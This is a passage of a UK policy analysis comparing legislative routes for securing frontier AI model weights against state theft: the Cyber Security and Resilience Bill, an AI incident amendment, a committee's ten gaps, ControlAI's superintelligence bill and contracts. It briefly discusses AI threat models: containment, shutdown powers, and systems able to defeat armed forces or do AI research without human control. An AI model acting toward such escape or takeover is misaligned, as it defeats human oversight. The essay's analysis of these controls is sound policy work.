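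As introduced, the Bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site only for itself. Any British site able to train a leading AI model would be far above both thresholds. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the Bill also covers companies established abroad if they provide the relevant services in the UK.

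Whether the Bill covers an AI developer as such is much less clear. The digital services in the 2018 Regulations are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron that would have added "an AI product or service", to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. Even then, its duty would cover the systems it uses to provide that service, so a newly trained model on a separate network could fall outside the duty.

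Ministers could not easily have fixed this by amendment, because amendments have to be relevant to a bill's subject. According to UK Parliament, the Bill's long title limits it to systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". Protecting an unreleased model from theft has little to do with keeping hospitals and power stations running.

The Bill's maximum fines are also lower than the Act's. The Bill as introduced capped fines for most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For the invented developer with sales of £20 billion, 4% is £800 million. With a 3% chance of theft each year, a fine of that size would average £24 million a year, only just above the £20 million needed to make the developer buy the £40 million security measure.

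Ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and peers examined it in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. By 24 November MPs were considering the Lords amendments, and the Bill does not appear to have received Royal Assent by early December. At that stage the Houses can normally settle only their differences, so it is too late to add a general duty on AI developers. The Lords committee whose report Martin covered thought the Bill fell short of the necessary security standards even for the sectors it was written for, and urged ministers to widen its scope.

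Ministers can add further sectors by regulations. They could try to add AI development, but they would have to argue that the country depends on it from day to day. That argument is already plausible for running models that hospitals and banks use, but much less so for training new ones.

### National security directions

The Bill lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to take particular steps when a threat to its systems endangers national security. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate. When it introduced the Bill, the government gave stronger monitoring and isolating high-risk systems as examples of such steps.

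This power is wider than a designated vendor direction, which concerns one supplier's products in telecoms networks. If an intelligence service got into a British data centre, the minister could order the operator to disconnect the machines that held an AI model's weights. The minister could give the developer the same order only if the developer were itself a regulated company, and could give neither order until the government knew about the threat.

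Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that on 10 February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise these directions, even in redacted form. The minister answered "Yes", but Spencer was still pursuing the point two weeks later. An AI law should state in its text who can scrutinise such directions, as the earlier clause on restricted suppliers does by sending withheld directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

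### The October amendment on AI incidents

Some parliamentarians wanted the Bill to include emergency powers over AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley at the Commons report stage, would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Peers were calling for a kill switch at about the same time. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. The government rejected the kill switch that month.

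Ministers chose a narrower aim. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could help organisations report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk and learn from AI incidents. According to Telecompaper, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. It also proposed to limit sharing information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Britain could still tell American agencies about a breach at an American developer under this limit.

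Smith describes much broader powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Both accounts may be accurate, because the government has described the purpose of the power, while Smith describes how far a minister could take it. How far it could be taken matters more in judging the clause, since a later minister may have a different purpose.

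| Question | What the government has described | Smith's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can be inspected or tested? | Detail to follow in regulations | AI companies, including developers whose models a regulated company uses |
| Where? | Detail to follow in regulations | Anywhere in the world |
| After what event? | AI cyber security incidents, with an interest in near misses | "Very broad discretion" |
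| What is left to regulations? | The working rules, after consultation with industry | So much that Parliament cannot judge the power |

Smith's best point is that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause, because ministers tabled it at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes. Smith expected a single day of debate to be the only real chance to examine it. By contrast, Parliament scrutinised the telecoms powers to make regulations for almost a year. If ministers later use regulations to decide who is covered and what counts as an incident, MPs will probably be able to approve or reject the regulations but not amend them.

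Smith also warns that if an energy company used an AI model, even a freely downloadable one, the model's developer could be covered as a critical supplier. This is plausible if the company uses the model over the internet, because a failure at the developer could interrupt the company's work. It is doubtful if the company downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. Under the Bill as introduced, a critical supplier has to supply the regulated company directly, and an attack on the developer's systems would not affect the downloaded copy. The regulations should expressly exclude this second case, because a developer cannot know who has downloaded its model.

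The main doubt about model weights is whether their theft would count as an "AI cyber security incident". The government's examples concern AI systems that cause harm or help attackers. A spy who copied the weights without harming any essential service might not have caused such an incident, depending on how ministers define the term.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the widest official proposal in its report of 18 November 2026. It found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and identified ten gaps. Security against theft is not one of them, although the fourth, on containment, comes close. The opening chapter cites the director general of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, which is a different problem from a state stealing the model.

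The table compares the committee's list with the security duties proposed in earlier sections.

| Gap | Would a security statute fill it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Partly, by defining a model compromise |
| 2. Legal powers to gain access to models | Partly, for inspecting security and checking whether a model is covered |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Only for claims about security |
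| 4. Controls on internal use, training and containment | Largely for containment, little for the rest |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | No |
| 6. Compulsory incident reporting | Yes, for model compromises |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Barely; it could halt new training, and stop a service only during a theft |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | No |
| 9. Liability and redress | Only for victims of a breach, and they would struggle to prove their case |
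| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | No, though the regulator could interview former staff |

A security statute would therefore address only a small part of the committee's concerns. The committee describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international agreement. It wants the government to explain how these would fit together. A security statute would be an example of targeted legislation.

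The government does not appear to have published a formal reply, which select committees normally receive within two months. Its ministers have given conflicting indications, with Burnham supporting independent verification and Reynolds refusing to require independent tests by law. The committee also acknowledges that its proposals face a difficulty because companies based in the United States and China make most of the advanced models.

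### A wider AI safety bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no bill has appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a critic's complaint that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be. This is a stronger industry objection than a general dislike of regulation, because a developer needs to know what the law will require before it leases a building for its most sensitive computers, and it cannot learn this from repeated promises of a bill. A short security statute with a published draft code would reduce that uncertainty more than another consultation on AI in general.

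The best argument for a wide bill is that the harms overlap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For theft, that is the developer or its host. For a discriminatory recruitment tool, it may be the developer, the software company that built the tool or the employer. A bill covering both would have to divide responsibility along many supply chains, which takes time and gives opponents more to object to.

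Ministers have not adopted the broad approach either. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a private member's bill to create a single AI authority. When he led a debate on the subject in June, the minister began the reply by describing AI's "transformative potential" for growth and productivity, according to Parallel Parliament.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop the most dangerous systems from being built, and has drafted a complete bill to do so. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines artificial superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Developing one intentionally or recklessly would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover,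 whichever was greater.

The draft would also restrict steps towards such a system. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in "precursor skills", which include breaking into computers, manipulating people and acquiring money without meaningful human direction. Using AI to do AI research with little human control would be a crime. After a conviction, a court would have to order the model weights destroyed unless it needed them as evidence.

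The strongest argument for this bill is that security duties become useless once models reach a certain level of capability. If a model can defeat a country's army and police, a locked room and a second person's approval will not contain it, and a thief who copied it could not control it either. Parliament would then need to act before anyone trained the model. If this premise is right, a security statute is an interim measure.

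The draft bill would, however, catch much useful work. A developer that improved its model's hacking ability to find and repair security flaws would face a presumption that this work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The bill would also have little effect on training in California, where a British court would struggle to punish anyone. It would not solve the immediate problem, because the models that spies would want to steal today fall short of its definition of superintelligence.

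ControlAI would require designated providers of computing power in the UK to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one uses and, if known, why. A security regulator could use the register to find a company like Birchwood, the invented start-up that has no sales but holds a dangerous model. The register would not include companies that rented computing power abroad.

### Contracts and voluntary agreements

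Ministers could start using contracts immediately. A department that buys access to a model could require the developer to meet a security standard and admit an auditor. A contract also avoids the problem of foreign jurisdiction, because the developer would have agreed to inspections abroad, in Oregon for example.

The security measures a government can obtain through a contract depend on how much the contract is worth to the developer. Suppose the government pays a developer £50 million a year, of which £10 million is profit. The developer would probably accept a £2 million security measure to keep the business, and refuse the £40 million measure in the earlier example. If several allied governments together provided £50 million in profit and all asked for the £40 million measure, the developer would have a reason to agree. A government could cancel its contract if the developer broke its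 promise, but could normally recover only its own losses, not those of hospitals attacked with a stolen model.

Voluntary agreements can cover developers that sell nothing to the state. The government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these are not legally binding. According to Narayan's October statement, ministers had spent weeks talking to the laboratories and the American government, at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, to keep the AI Security Institute's access to models before release. The institute was by then testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that persuasion can work, but also that Britain has to keep renewing arrangements that a statute would make permanent.

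### Duties before anything goes wrong

The October amendment would apply after an incident, whereas a sector statute could impose duties beforehand. Investigating incidents has worked well in aviation, where the findings from one crash help to prevent others. But aviation authorities also certify aircraft and license pilots before anyone flies. If they could act only after a crash, they could not stop an unsafe airline from flying until it had crashed.

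The case for acting earlier is stronger for AI model weights. If eight developers each had a 3% chance of a theft every year, there would be about one theft every four years on average. A regulator that had to wait for a theft would therefore visit about one developer with weak security in that time, and only if someone had discovered the theft. By then, the state that took the weights could have been using them for months.

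If ministers defined near misses broadly, the October power would be used far more often. The reporting triggers proposed earlier might produce about 120 notices a year, and each could justify an inspection. Inspectors would still have no standard to apply. In the earlier example of the 500 engineers, an inspector could describe the weakness, but the developer would have broken no duty by not fixing it.

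The Daisy case shows that under the Act, Ofcom can look for such failures without waiting for an incident. A sector statute for AI would let a regulator require two-person approval, test it with dummy weights, and penalise a developer that refused, before a spy had tried to get in. It would also specify what the developer must build. Incident powers give companies a reason to cooperate with investigators, but leave them guessing what an investigator will later consider adequate.

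A security statute would do little about an AI agent that disrupted a water company because the company had configured it badly. The Bill suits that case because it already regulates the water company, so the government should keep both.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Precision against state threats | Flexibility | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sector statute like the Act | About two years from introduction at the telecoms pace; perhaps 14 months if ministers draft the regulations alongside the bill | High; Parliament can name weights, training methods and the attacker | Good if a code can change quickly | All leading developers and their hosts, subject to the limits on enforcement abroad |
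| The Bill and its AI amendment | Fastest of the laws, but regulations and consultation must follow | Low for theft; fairly good for attacks on essential services | Very good for ministers, at the cost of parliamentary control | Essential services, UK data centres and some suppliers; developers uncertain |
| Wider AI safety bill | Slowest, since ministers disagree about its main elements | Depends on whether security survives the bargaining | Good for new harms, but broad duties are hard to interpret | Widest, including uses that pose no state threat |
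| Contracts and voluntary agreements | Weeks or months | High for measures that a developer will accept | Very good; the parties can renegotiate | Only developers that agree |

The two-year estimate for a new statute is based on the Act, whose duties began in October 2022, almost two years after ministers introduced the bill in November 2020. At that pace, an AI bill introduced in spring 2027 would take effect in early 2029. Ministers could avoid most of the wait between the bill passing and its duties starting by publishing the regulations and the first code in draft while Parliament debated the bill.

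Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. It passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 in four days. A year later, the High Court ruled that a central part of the Act was inconsistent with EU law, the kind of problem hurried drafting can miss. If a theft forced ministers to legislate in a week, a one-year power to order specific improvements would be safer than a full set of duties.

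On this evidence, the sector statute is the best route for protecting model weights. Parliament set a precedent with telecoms. The cross-sector Regulations of 2018 already existed when it passed the Act in 2021, but it still gave operators their own law because the dangers in their networks needed detailed treatment. In the meantime, ministers should use contracts, starting with cheap measures that developers have already promised to take. Once they have regulations, they should also use the October power to learn what goes wrong. They should not wait for agreement on a wider AI bill, since Parliament could later add to a security statute without rewriting it.

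Having two laws would create some overlap. A British data centre that stored weights for an AI developer would have duties under both, and could receive conflicting orders. A short clause could deal with most of this:

> **Overlap with the Network and Information Systems Regulations**
>
> (1) A host with duties under both this Act and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 must meet whichever requirement better protects a covered model's weights.
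>
> (2) A single notice sent to both regulators satisfies both reporting duties if it meets the earlier deadline and contains the information each duty requires.
>
> (3) If a national security direction conflicts with an order under this Act, the host must follow the direction and tell the regulator at once.
>
> (4) Before giving a direction that would leave an intruder with access to a covered model's weights, the Secretary of State must consult the regulator, unless there is no time.

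Subsection (4) covers a conflict that could easily arise between intelligence officers and the regulator. The officers sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a few days to find out who it is and what else it has reached, while the regulator would want the machines disconnected immediately. Watching may be the right choice on an ordinary network, but if the machines hold model weights, the intruder could use those days to copy them.
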